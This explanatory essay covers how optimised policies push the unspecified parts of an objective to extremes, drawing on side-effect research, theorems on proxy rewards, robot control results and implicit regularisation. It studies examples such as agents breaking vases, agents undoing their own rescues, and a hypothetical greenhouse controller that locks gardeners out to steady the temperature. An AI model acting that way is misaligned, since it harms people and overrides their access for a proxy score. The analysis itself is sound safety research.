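# When learned policies push the unspecified parts of an objective to extremes

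## What does it mean for an objective to leave something unspecified?

Engineers who train a machine to act give it an objective, a numerical score for how well it is doing. The score covers a few features of the world and omits almost everything else. Suppose a household robot earns points for a tidy floor, using a formula that counts patches of dirt but has no term for the vase in the hallway. The designers left the vase out because they never thought of it or assumed that any sensible cleaner would go round it, not because they considered it worthless. The vase is an unspecified variable, and what happens to it depends on how the robot learns and what lies along its route.

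*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that breaks a vase to introduce side effects, which are changes in unspecified variables that an agent causes while it pursues its task. A designer who worries about the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the house also has electrical sockets, walls and a cat, and nobody can list everything that would need a penalty. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a home or an office already reflects what people want from it.

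Such accidents have happened with real machines. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing them around the house. The smearing presumably did nothing for the robot's task. A machine can make a large change to the world because it fails to detect something, even when its reward doesn't encourage that change.

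### Reward, policy and training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, for what it does. Since that number rarely captures everything the designers have in mind (the true reward), researchers often call it a proxy reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to probabilities of actions. This definition also covers chatbots. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the language model as the policy and the next piece of text as the action.

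Policy-gradient training lets the policy act, looks at the rewards, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. In REINFORCE, one of the foundational methods, each update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α∇J(πₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and ∇J for the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule to study the fine-tuning of language models, and grades the result by how far its expected reward falls short of the optimum. By that measure two policies with the same shortfall are equally good, even if one of them breaks the vase every morning.

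Nothing in the update refers to the vase. Training can still change how the robot treats the vase if the vase affects the reward, or if the weights that govern this behavior also govern something else that training is adjusting. The behavior can also change by chance.

The last basic term is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀ facing the same choice, it is the sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), measured in nats. If the starting robot takes the path through the vase half the time and the trained robot takes it 99 per cent of the time, the divergence at that fork is about 0.64 nats. If the starting robot had taken that path only 1 per cent of the time, the divergence would be about 4.5 nats.

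Developers of language models often subtract a multiple of this divergence, β × KL, from the reward to penalise the policy for moving away from where it began. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that optimisation needs a constraint because the reward is at best a proxy. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) includes the KL term in its objective but, following earlier work, sets β to zero. No term in the objective then favours the starting policy, so if the trained policy stays close to it, the training procedure must be the cause.

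### Russell's claim

The best-known statement about unspecified variables comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He made it in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment published on the website Edge in November 2014. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier treated the fear of autonomous machines as a mythology that distracts from practical harms. Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas.

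For the robot, n is the number of things about the house that its actions could change, and k is the number of patches of dirt. An extreme value is at or near the limit of what is feasible, or far outside the variable's normal range. A shattered vase, for example, is as broken as a vase can be.

The word "often" is important in Russell's claim, but others tend to drop it when they repeat the claim. The *Edge instantiation* article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, reports Russell as observing that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to set *all* the unconstrained aspects to extremes. The article also describes a systematic pull towards the edge of the space of solutions. The claim about *all* unconstrained aspects is too strong, because a robot that maximises floor tidiness has no reason to turn the vase the deepest possible blue. This example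 doesn't contradict Russell's own version, but that version is hard to use until someone says how often, for which variables and under what kind of training. Russell gives no proof in his comment and does not try to answer those questions.

The sentence is also about a system that is optimising, but a trained policy is whatever the updates had produced when training stopped. It may fall short of the optimum or be one of many policies that earn the same reward. The claim is also less obvious when the objective asks for an ordinary amount of something rather than as much as possible.

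Russell later argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify objectives completely, so machines should remain uncertain about what people want. Such machines would generally avoid changing features of the world whose value they do not know. Their restraint would come from uncertainty that their designers built in, which ordinary training does not provide. If a robot with a fixed reward for tidy floors avoids breaking the vase, something else must explain it.

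### Flat and coupled variables

Unspecified variables differ in how they affect the achievable proxy reward. Let V(x) be the highest proxy reward any policy could earn with a given variable held at x for a whole run. We call the variable flat if V(x) is the same for every feasible x, and coupled otherwise.

The vase's colour is flat because the best possible cleaning run scores the same whether the vase is red or blue. Its position is coupled if it stands on the shortest path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes this case: an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, a vase on the direct route will break if the agent walks into it, and a detour takes slightly longer. To use invented numbers, if the reward is 100 minus the number of steps, and the direct route takes ten steps and the detour twelve, the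 best score is 90 with a broken vase and 88 with an intact one. The difference is only two points, but a perfect maximiser will break the vase to gain them because the reward gives no value to keeping it intact. Amodei and colleagues made the same point when they warned of major disruptions in return for "even a tiny advantage".

A variable can become coupled to the objective through the workings of the environment, as here, where a solid object stands in the way. It can also become coupled through shared resources. Arbital's article uses the example of rewarding a machine for the number of smiling faces it brings about. That objective does not include the size of each face, but smaller faces use less of the available material, so the solution with the most faces makes each one as small as possible.

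The last way an unspecified feature can come to affect the score is through an error in the reward. Suppose the robot's dirt sensor registers brown glaze as mud. The vase's colour, which had no effect on the score before, now lowers it, so the robot can score higher by covering the vase or getting rid of it. Whether the score is flat with respect to a feature therefore depends on the task, the surroundings and the sensor together, and a designer cannot determine it from a list of the features that the reward leaves out.

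*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test world that makes the difference easy to see. Agents move around a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and earn points for creating or removing certain patterns and for reaching an exit. Green patterns are deliberately worth nothing. In one kind of level, the way to the exit leads through either a fragile green pattern or a chaotic yellow one that soon regrows, and walking through the green is far easier. An agent that maximises reward therefore tramples the green pattern, because its cells are coupled to the reward through the route to the exit, even though they have no reward value themselves.

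The reward gives no direct incentive to change a flat variable or to protect it, so a robot that splashes bleach on the vase in passing loses no points.

### Default compared with what?

To say that a policy left something alone, we need a default, which is the value that thing would otherwise have had. Three defaults are in use here, and the same behaviour can count as leaving something alone under one but not under another.

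The inaction default is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, reports that most approaches to side effects start from this default. It suits a vase on a shelf, but Amodei and colleagues noticed that it suits a robot carrying a heavy box much less well, because stopping suddenly may be far from passive. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of a driver for whom doing nothing from this moment on means letting go of the steering wheel.

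The starting-policy default is the policy's behaviour before training began, and the KL term measures departures from it. For a language model, the starting policy is a network that has already learned from a large amount of human text and picked up habits from it. For a robot that learns from scratch, the starting policy is close to noise, so this default is nearly the same as the random-policy default, which is the behaviour of an agent that picks its actions by chance. The random policy is useful because it shows how much disturbance comes from just moving about.

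A robot whose starting policy already breaks the vase can finish training with a KL divergence of zero from that policy and still break the vase in every run. The divergence is zero because the policy has not changed, but breaking the vase every time is the worst possible result when compared with inaction.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Krakovna and colleagues built a small world in which a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a large departure from the inaction default. When the researchers penalised such departures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break.

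Falling back on the world's starting state doesn't help either. In another of their environments, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents that were penalized for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

SafeLife measures one behaviour against two defaults, the untrained policy and inaction. As agents learned the task, their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent from the level at the start of training. After that, further gains in skill made them no safer, and their score stayed far from the zero that a perfectly safe agent would get on a comparison with inaction. The agents therefore became more careful than the untrained policy but still did a lot of damage compared with inaction. A claim that training "preserves" or "disrupts" something means little unless it specifies the default.

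### Staying put, drifting and going to the limit

Once a default is fixed, an unspecified variable can do one of three things during training. It can stay close to the default. It can drift away in no consistent direction, because nothing in the training constrains it. Or training can push it in one direction until it reaches the edge of its feasible range, when each step that way slightly increases the reward.

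Repeating the training with only the random seed changed (the number that determines the computer's random choices) would in principle distinguish these cases. A variable that stays put would end near the default every time. One that drifts would end in different places. One under pressure from the reward would move in the same direction each time, and would move further if the system optimised harder.

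A single broken vase does not show which of the three happened. Vases break easily and do not mend, so a robot moving at random will eventually break one even with no reward for doing so. Drift can therefore also end at a limit when the environment is fragile. The SafeLife figures fit this, since side effects were highest before the agents had learned anything.

The best-documented case of drift comes from systems that predict rather than act. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained production-grade systems for images, medical records and language, varying only incidental choices such as the random seed. In every application they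 examined, the resulting predictors performed equally well on the ordinary test but differed on stress tests of behaviour it did not cover. Applying this finding to policies is an inference, since a predictor does not alter the world it observes, but a flat variable leaves a policy with the same kind of freedom.

Research on overfitting also studies this freedom. A network with more adjustable weights than data points can usually fit its data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the training algorithm determines which one it finds. In some settings, that is the fit with the smallest weights. If training has a similar bias when the network is a policy and the objective leaves open what to do about a vase, some unspecified variables may stay near their defaults even though no term in the objective keeps them there.

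## When does the best solution put an unmentioned variable at its limit?

How a learning algorithm treats the vase depends partly on what the highest-scoring solution would do to it. We can find that solution without any learning, by maximizing the objective within the limits of what is feasible. For some objectives, the maximum has every unmentioned variable at its limit, so a system that leaves those variables alone scores lower than it could.

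### A theorem about shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something people value. True utility, U, increases when any one attribute increases and the others stay the same. The designers cannot fully specify U, so they give a robot a proxy reward that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and increases with each of those J.

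The robot faces two kinds of limit. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases strictly with every attribute. One can think of C as the resources a state requires minus the resources available, so increasing any attribute requires more resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make only two assumptions about the path along which the robot moves the world: every state on it is feasible, and the proxy reward approaches the highest value possible in any feasible state. They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has its lowest possible value there.

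Suppose the world has settled at a feasible state s\* that earns the most proxy reward, and some unmentioned attribute k is still above its minimum. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves the proxy reward unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, but it brings C strictly below zero, which frees part of the budget. Because C is continuous, the robot can then raise one of the attributes in the proxy by a small amount δ and stay within the budget. This new state is feasible and earns more proxy reward than s\*, which contradicts the assumption that s\* earns the most, so k must be at its minimum.

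The best solution sets the unmentioned attributes to their minimum because they use up resources, regardless of whether they raise or lower true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts for its users. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Let each attribute have a lower bound of 0, so that the sum of squares increases with every attribute throughout the feasible range. The company can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so its proxy reward is the sum of those two.

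Suppose the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with a plain chronological feed that gives low revenue but high diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path from there to the optimum.

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
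| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares sum to 80, so a fifth of the budget is unused and revenue and engagement can increase without lowering diversity or well-being. Once the budget is used up, any further gain in revenue or engagement requires lowering diversity or well-being. These trades still raise true utility at first, up to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, true utility falls while the proxy reward continues to rise.

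The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of budget when the robot spends slightly more on that attribute. Here it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and about 0.08 for diversity, so shifting resources towards revenue raises true utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it is about 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for diversity, so the same shift loses seven times as much as it gains. The company's proxy was sensible at the start, but the company kept it too long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can secure steady improvement by repeatedly revising the proxy to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, as long as the robot moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

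The last stretch of the path does the most damage and adds the least proxy reward. Going from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the optimum increases the proxy reward by about one per cent and eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being. A system that reached 99 per cent of the best proxy reward could therefore still have about one unit of each, and a system that reached 90 per cent could have about three. Either system could also have none, since the proxy does not reward keeping them. Theorem 1 covers only the exact optimum, not how quickly a system approaches it or how far short of it a trained policy will stop.

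### What the shared budget contributes

The proof's claim that lowering k frees some of the budget depends on the assumption that C increases with every attribute. Suppose instead that the website's attributes drew on two separate budgets, so that the squares of revenue and engagement could sum to at most 50 and the squares of diversity and well-being to at most 72. The proxy reward would then be highest when revenue and engagement were both 5, whatever the values of diversity and well-being. The state (5, 5, 6, 6) has a true utility of 22 and the state (5, 5, 0, 0) has a true utility of 10, but both earn the maximum proxy reward of 10. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because cutting diversity doesn't free any budget for revenue.

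Under the single budget, diversity is coupled to the proxy reward, because holding diversity at x limits the reward to at most √(2(100 − x²)), which is 14.1 when x is 0 and 11.3 when x is 6. Under separate budgets, diversity is flat, because the best proxy reward is 10 at every feasible level of diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C rises strictly with every attribute, which implies that every unmentioned attribute is coupled. The theorem then gives the direction in which each unmentioned attribute moves.

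How well this assumption fits depends on the machine and its surroundings. A floor-cleaning robot competes with the vase for a strip of hallway, but with almost nothing else in the house. A company that runs a large website competes for its users' time with everything else they might do. Russell's claim that optimisers often set unconstrained variables to extreme values is best supported for variables that use the same money, time, space or attention as the task, though this is an inference from the theorem.

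If the robot could hold the unmentioned attributes at their starting values, the problem would disappear. In the example, it would stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a true utility of 19.5, which is slightly below the best possible but well above the starting point. Every gain in proxy reward along the way would be an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for the general model and see it as a reason to work on impact penalties, though they concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large set of things that nobody has listed.

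### When the extreme is harmful

An attribute's minimum can be the best place for it. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy drives x to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 requires, but this also maximises true utility, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and both count equally toward the limit of 5.

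Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition for serious harm. For every level of true utility u, the set of states that respect the budget and have a true utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Going far enough in any direction then either breaks the budget or brings true utility below u. When this condition holds, only the lower bounds limit the damage. For any u, however low, true utility ends at or below u if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. The condition is also necessary, so this guarantee fails without compactness.

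Another of Neth's examples shows the role of the lower bound. The two features are happiness x and beauty y, each with a minimum of 0, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32. Optimising a proxy that covers only happiness gives a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0. If the minimum for beauty is −10 instead, the same proxy gives a happiness of about 4.32 and a beauty of −10, for a true utility of about −5.7. The optimiser gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and it would give up more if the minimum were lower.

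Neth uses the original version, with its minimum of 0, to argue that compactness is the wrong test. It is too weak because it holds both when maximising happiness lowers true utility and when it doesn't. If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at (2, 2), the lower bound on beauty prevents any loss and true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a floor. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The set is no longer compact, since there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet maximising the proxy still moves the world into the same corner and away from the best state.

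These are good objections to Theorem 2 as an account of harm, but they don't affect Theorem 1. Whether an unmentioned variable goes to its limit depends on the strictly increasing constraint, not on compactness.

Listing every attribute would not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but weigh them wrongly. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that every point on the frontier, however little people like it, maximizes some proxy of this kind. In their example, an agent managing a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still serves as many meals as possible to people who hate the food.

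The optimum for the website depends on the proxy's weights. If the proxy gives diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement, the optimum is about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a true utility of 19. With a tenth of the weight, it is about (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), with a true utility of 15.5. Even a small weight keeps an attribute above its minimum here, though only slightly. Cross and colleagues prove that very bad proxies exist, but they note that their theorem doesn't give the probability that training would produce one.

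In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find a similar rise and fall with a different model. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. But if a supremely capable robot maximises a score that comes from an untrained network, it will rearrange its surroundings to suit an arbitrary formula. Marklund and colleagues assume that nearly all conceivable outcomes are close to worthless and that the present state of the world is much better than those. Under their conditions, a perfect maximiser is safe only if its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent of limited ability can do better than both doing nothing and maximising fully, much as the website did best at (5, 5, 5, 5). The conclusion is less convincing to a reader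 who doubts that most outcomes are close to worthless.

### Asking for an ordinary amount

These results all concern objectives for which more is always better, but designers often want a moderate amount of something. Suppose the website's owners ask for revenue and engagement of exactly 3 each and reward the system for getting close to those targets. The system can move from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (3, 3, 6, 6), which hits both targets without changing diversity or well-being, uses 90 of the 100 units in the budget and raises true utility to 18. The state (3, 3, 0, 0) also hits the targets, so the objective doesn't protect diversity and well-being, but the system no longer gains anything by sacrificing them.

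This works only if the target is easy to reach. If the owners asked for 6 and 6, those two attributes would use 72 units and leave only 28 for diversity and well-being, which currently use 72. Reaching an unusual value of one variable tends to require unusual values of others.

The argument becomes weaker once the world contains chance. Imagine a machine that must keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees and receives a reward of −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature. The weather changes and gardeners come in and out, so T varies. The average reward is then

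−Var(T) − (E[T] − 20)²

where E[T] is the average temperature and Var(T) is its variance, the average squared distance from that average. Once the machine has the average right, the second term is zero and the only way to earn more is to reduce the variance. If the temperature typically strays by one degree, the average reward is −1. If locking the door cuts this to half a degree, the average reward rises to −0.25. The objective does not mention whether gardeners can get in, but a perfect maximiser would lock them out.

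A modest temperature target therefore also rewards the machine for pushing the variance towards zero. Ordinary greenhouses don't hold the temperature that steady, and doing so might involve sealed vents, spare heaters and control over anyone who might interfere. Replacing the exact target with a comfortable range does not fully remove the incentive. If the machine receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is between 18 and 22 degrees and 0 otherwise, its average reward is the probability of being in that range. Raising this probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent still increases the reward. The incentive disappears only if some ordinary policy already keeps the temperature in range with certainty.

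However, the greenhouse machine's reward can never exceed 0, so after it has locked the door it can gain at most another 0.25. A small penalty for each extra heater or lock could outweigh that gain. An open-ended objective may have no such ceiling, and a fixed penalty that deters the optimiser today may be too small when it finds a better plan. Moderate targets therefore reduce the gain from extremes without ruling them out.

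### Why free effort leads to full force

Robot control is a useful test because researchers can derive the optimum and compare trained policies with it. Rewards for simulated robots often cover speed or posture but leave out effort, meaning how hard each motor pushes. People who train these robots have noticed for years that the policies tend to switch the motors from one limit to the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

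Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain the pattern with a classic result from control theory. Let s be the state of the robot and a the force of one motor, between −1 and 1. The state changes at the rate

f(s) + g(s)a

so the force enters in a straight line: twice the force has twice the effect on the rate of change. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of effort.

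Pontryagin's maximum principle gives a condition that every optimal controller has to meet. At each moment its action must maximise a quantity called the Hamiltonian,

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the current state would be worth over the rest of the run. Only two parts of H depend on the action. Writing q for p·g(s), the value of pushing slightly harder right now, the controller has to choose a to maximise

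qa − c(a).

If effort carries no penalty, c is zero and the objective reduces to qa, which is a straight line in a. A straight line on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so the best action is full force forwards when q is positive and full force backwards when q is negative, however small q is.

If the objective includes a penalty of |a| for effort, the controller maximises qa − |a|. Each unit of force in the right direction adds |q| and incurs a penalty of 1, so the motor should stay off when |q| is below 1 and run at full force when |q| is above 1. The penalty adds an off setting to full force in either direction, but no intermediate settings. Engineers call this bang-off-bang control.

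With an effort penalty of a², the controller maximises qa − a², which peaks at a = q/2. The best force now varies smoothly with its usefulness, q, and reaches the limit only when |q| is 2 or more. The table gives the best action for a few values of q.

| Value of pushing harder (q) | Effort is free | Effort costs its size | Effort costs its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undetermined | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
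| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When effort is free and q is exactly 0, every action gives the same H and the principle does not select one. For example, if a motor has come loose from the robot, its force affects nothing, so q is always 0 and its setting is a flat variable. But q can also be 0 when the action still matters. Once a cart has arrived at its target, only zero force keeps it there, and Pontryagin's condition alone cannot identify that choice. A controller restricted to full force would have to reverse the force extremely fast, over and over, to hold the cart in place.

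The website's diversity and the motor's force both reach their limits because each small move towards the limit brings a small gain that nothing offsets. Diversity always moves towards its lower limit, because less diversity means more revenue. The best limit for the motor's force changes during a run, so the average force may be close to zero even though the robot never uses a moderate force.

The derivation assumes continuous time, no randomness, and force that enters the equations of motion linearly. Simulated robots act in small time steps, for which Pontryagin's principle needs further assumptions. Seyde and colleagues tested robots that made 40 to 100 decisions a second, and judged these steps short enough for the theory to be a good approximation.

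### What trained controllers do

Seyde and colleagues ran their tests in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a dog. They trained policies with four quite different algorithms. PPO, SAC and MPO learn from experience without building a model of the environment, while DreamerV2 learns one from images. Each algorithm normally uses a Gaussian policy, which draws every motor command from a bell curve and can therefore choose any force in the range. The researchers also trained a version that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor.

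On most tasks, the two-valued policies performed about as well as the Gaussian ones. The Gaussian policies could produce intermediate actions but rarely did. For those trained with MPO, histograms of actions over 1,000 steps peak at both ends of the range for the walker, the four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. None of these tasks penalizes effort.

The clearest exceptions are the two tasks in the set that do penalize squared effort. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The Gaussian policy used full force for the swing and then almost none while balancing. The two-valued policy could also balance the pole, but only by constantly pushing the cart from side to side, which incurred a penalty at every step. The other task is a walking humanoid, where the use of extreme actions varied between joints and between training runs that differed only in their random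 seed. Both exceptions are expected from the theory, since a squared penalty generally favours intermediate forces.

A two-valued policy might also score well because it explores better. Violent movements carry a robot further, so it may find good behaviour sooner, and this could make up for a cruder final policy. To separate exploration from the quality of the final policy, Seyde and colleagues had new policies copy fully trained Gaussian ones. The new policies that could use only the extremes copied the originals well on every task except the humanoid. Rounding actions to the nearest limit therefore did little harm on the other tasks. Better exploration can't explain this result, because the new policies learned by copying.

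Adding a penalty for effort during training made the four-legged robot use less force, as intended, and a further penalty for abrupt changes made its movements smoother. However, its score on the original reward sometimes went down, and it coped only slightly better with faulty sensors and other disturbances. The effort penalty did more harm on tasks where reward was rare. Gaussian policies trained there with a squared penalty on effort never found the reward. They learned to save effort instead and ended with a return of zero. A penalty meant to keep a variable away from one extreme can push it to another, and in this case the robot stops moving.

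Later research has used this finding. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) matched leading methods with a simpler algorithm that chooses only between extreme actions. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) began training with a coarse set of actions and added finer ones later, because real robots wear out and waste energy when their motors switch abruptly between extremes. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) extends this idea by adding finer actions only where they seem useful.

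All this is strong evidence that extreme actions are good enough for many of these tasks, but weaker evidence that the tasks require them, since a moderate policy might earn the same reward. Two studies from 2026 help distinguish these possibilities.

Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, used a task whose best solution is known from theory. A cart on a frictionless track must come to rest near a target as fast as possible, which requires full force one way and then full force the other way. Policies trained with ordinary SAC took an average of 31.6 steps, against 30.3 for the ideal controller, although only 32 per cent of their actions were at 90 per cent of full force or more. A policy can therefore come within a few per cent of an extreme optimum while using mostly moderate actions. Shamass then added a training term that kept pushing the policy towards the limits.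 The share of near-limit actions rose to 99 per cent, but the cart almost never reached the target because the policy no longer switched direction at the right time.

The other study found extremes that the task did not require. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO with a standard Gaussian policy to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. About 89 per cent of the policy's muscle commands were within 5 per cent of a limit. When they replaced the Gaussian with a distribution confined to the allowed range, the share dropped to 15 per cent and the policy earned slightly more reward.

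Part of the cause was a bonus for randomness, which PPO often includes to keep a policy exploring. The Gaussian policy draws a number from an unlimited range, and the software then squeezes it into the range that the muscles accept. If the bonus depends on the number before squeezing, widening the bell curve always increases the bonus, even if most of the draws end up against a limit. He and colleagues compared three versions of a smoothly squeezed policy. The share of actions near a limit was 71 per cent with the bonus computed before squeezing, 30 per cent with no bonus, and 19 per cent with the bonus computed after squeezing. The version without a bonus earned the most reward on the walking task.

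The comparison was repeated with a simulated dog that has to stand up. Without a bonus, 23.6 per cent of its actions were near a limit. A direct penalty on large average commands cut this to 0.2 per cent, and the return was 484 instead of 464, a difference well within the variation between training runs. For policies at that level of skill, how hard the dog pushed seems to have made little difference to how well it stood. None of the policies had mastered the task, so a better-trained dog might still need extreme actions.

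## Where does gradient descent leave what the data do not determine?

Implicit regularisation is a training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well, without any instruction to do so. The theory is clearest for models that learn to predict from a fixed set of examples, and its simplest case is linear regression.

A linear model multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results. We write this prediction as w·x, where w is the list of weights. Training reduces the squared error over the examples,

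L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i. With more weights than examples, many perfect fits usually exist.

### Directions that never move

The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each term of the gradient ∇L(w) is the error on one example, a single number, times that example's input. A step of gradient descent subtracts α∇L(w) from the weights, where α is the step size, so it can only change them by some combination of the training inputs.

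Now take a direction v that is orthogonal to every training input, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for all i. Such directions always exist when there are more weights than examples. After one step, the component of the weights along v is

v·wₜ₊₁ = v·wₜ − α Σᵢ (wₜ·xᵢ − yᵢ)(v·xᵢ) = v·wₜ

The sum is zero because every v·xᵢ is zero, so this component keeps its initial value however long training lasts. It is also a flat variable, since no prediction on the training data depends on it.

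The same fact tells us where training ends. Suppose gradient descent starts at w₀ and reaches a perfect fit w\*. The difference w\* − w₀ is a combination of training inputs. Any other perfect fit w′ makes the same predictions on the training data as w\*, so w′ − w\* is orthogonal to every training input and therefore to w\* − w₀. By Pythagoras,

|w′ − w₀|² = |w\* − w₀|² + |w′ − w\*|²

Gradient descent therefore ends at w\*, the perfect fit nearest the starting weights. If all the weights start at zero, w\* is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

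*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that this holds for any loss that, like the squared error, is lowest at a single finite prediction. It also holds when each step uses only a random subset of the examples. The step size makes no difference as long as training converges.

### One equation, two weights

A model with weights w₁ and w₂ is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. It fits the example perfectly at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). From a start at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2).

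From a start at (0, 3), the first prediction is 6, which is 1 too high. The weights move back along the same direction until they reach (−0.2, 2.6). Gradient descent changes both weights but preserves the combination 2w₁ − w₂, which stays at −3 in this run and stayed at 0 in the first.

If we add a third weight whose input was zero in every training example, its gradient is always zero, so if it starts at 7, it ends at 7. For example, the model might predict how many minutes a robot needs to clean a hallway, with the third input set to 1 when there is a vase in it. If no training example had a vase, the trained model will add seven minutes when there is one, because gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value, whether or not that value is sensible.

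*Ridge Regularizaton* (Hastie, 2020) reviews ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty to the training objective, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. As λ shrinks towards zero, the best solution approaches (1, 2, 0) regardless of the start. The penalty sets whatever the data do not determine to zero, whereas plain gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, so the two agree only for a model that starts at zero.

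The preserved directions also cover less of the model's behaviour than one might expect. The input (0, 1) never occurs in the training data, but training from (0, 0) changes its prediction from 0 to 2 because (0, 1) overlaps with (1, 2). The prediction for (2, −1), which is orthogonal to (1, 2), stays at 0. A prediction is guaranteed not to change only if its input is orthogonal to everything in the training data, and few real situations differ that much from all the others. Noisy data can also put even the nearest perfect fit far from the starting point.

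### Near by which measure?

"Nearest" has meant Euclidean distance so far, but there are other ways to measure the size of a change. The table compares three perfect fits to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, each the smallest by a different measure.

| Perfect fit | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean length | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 |

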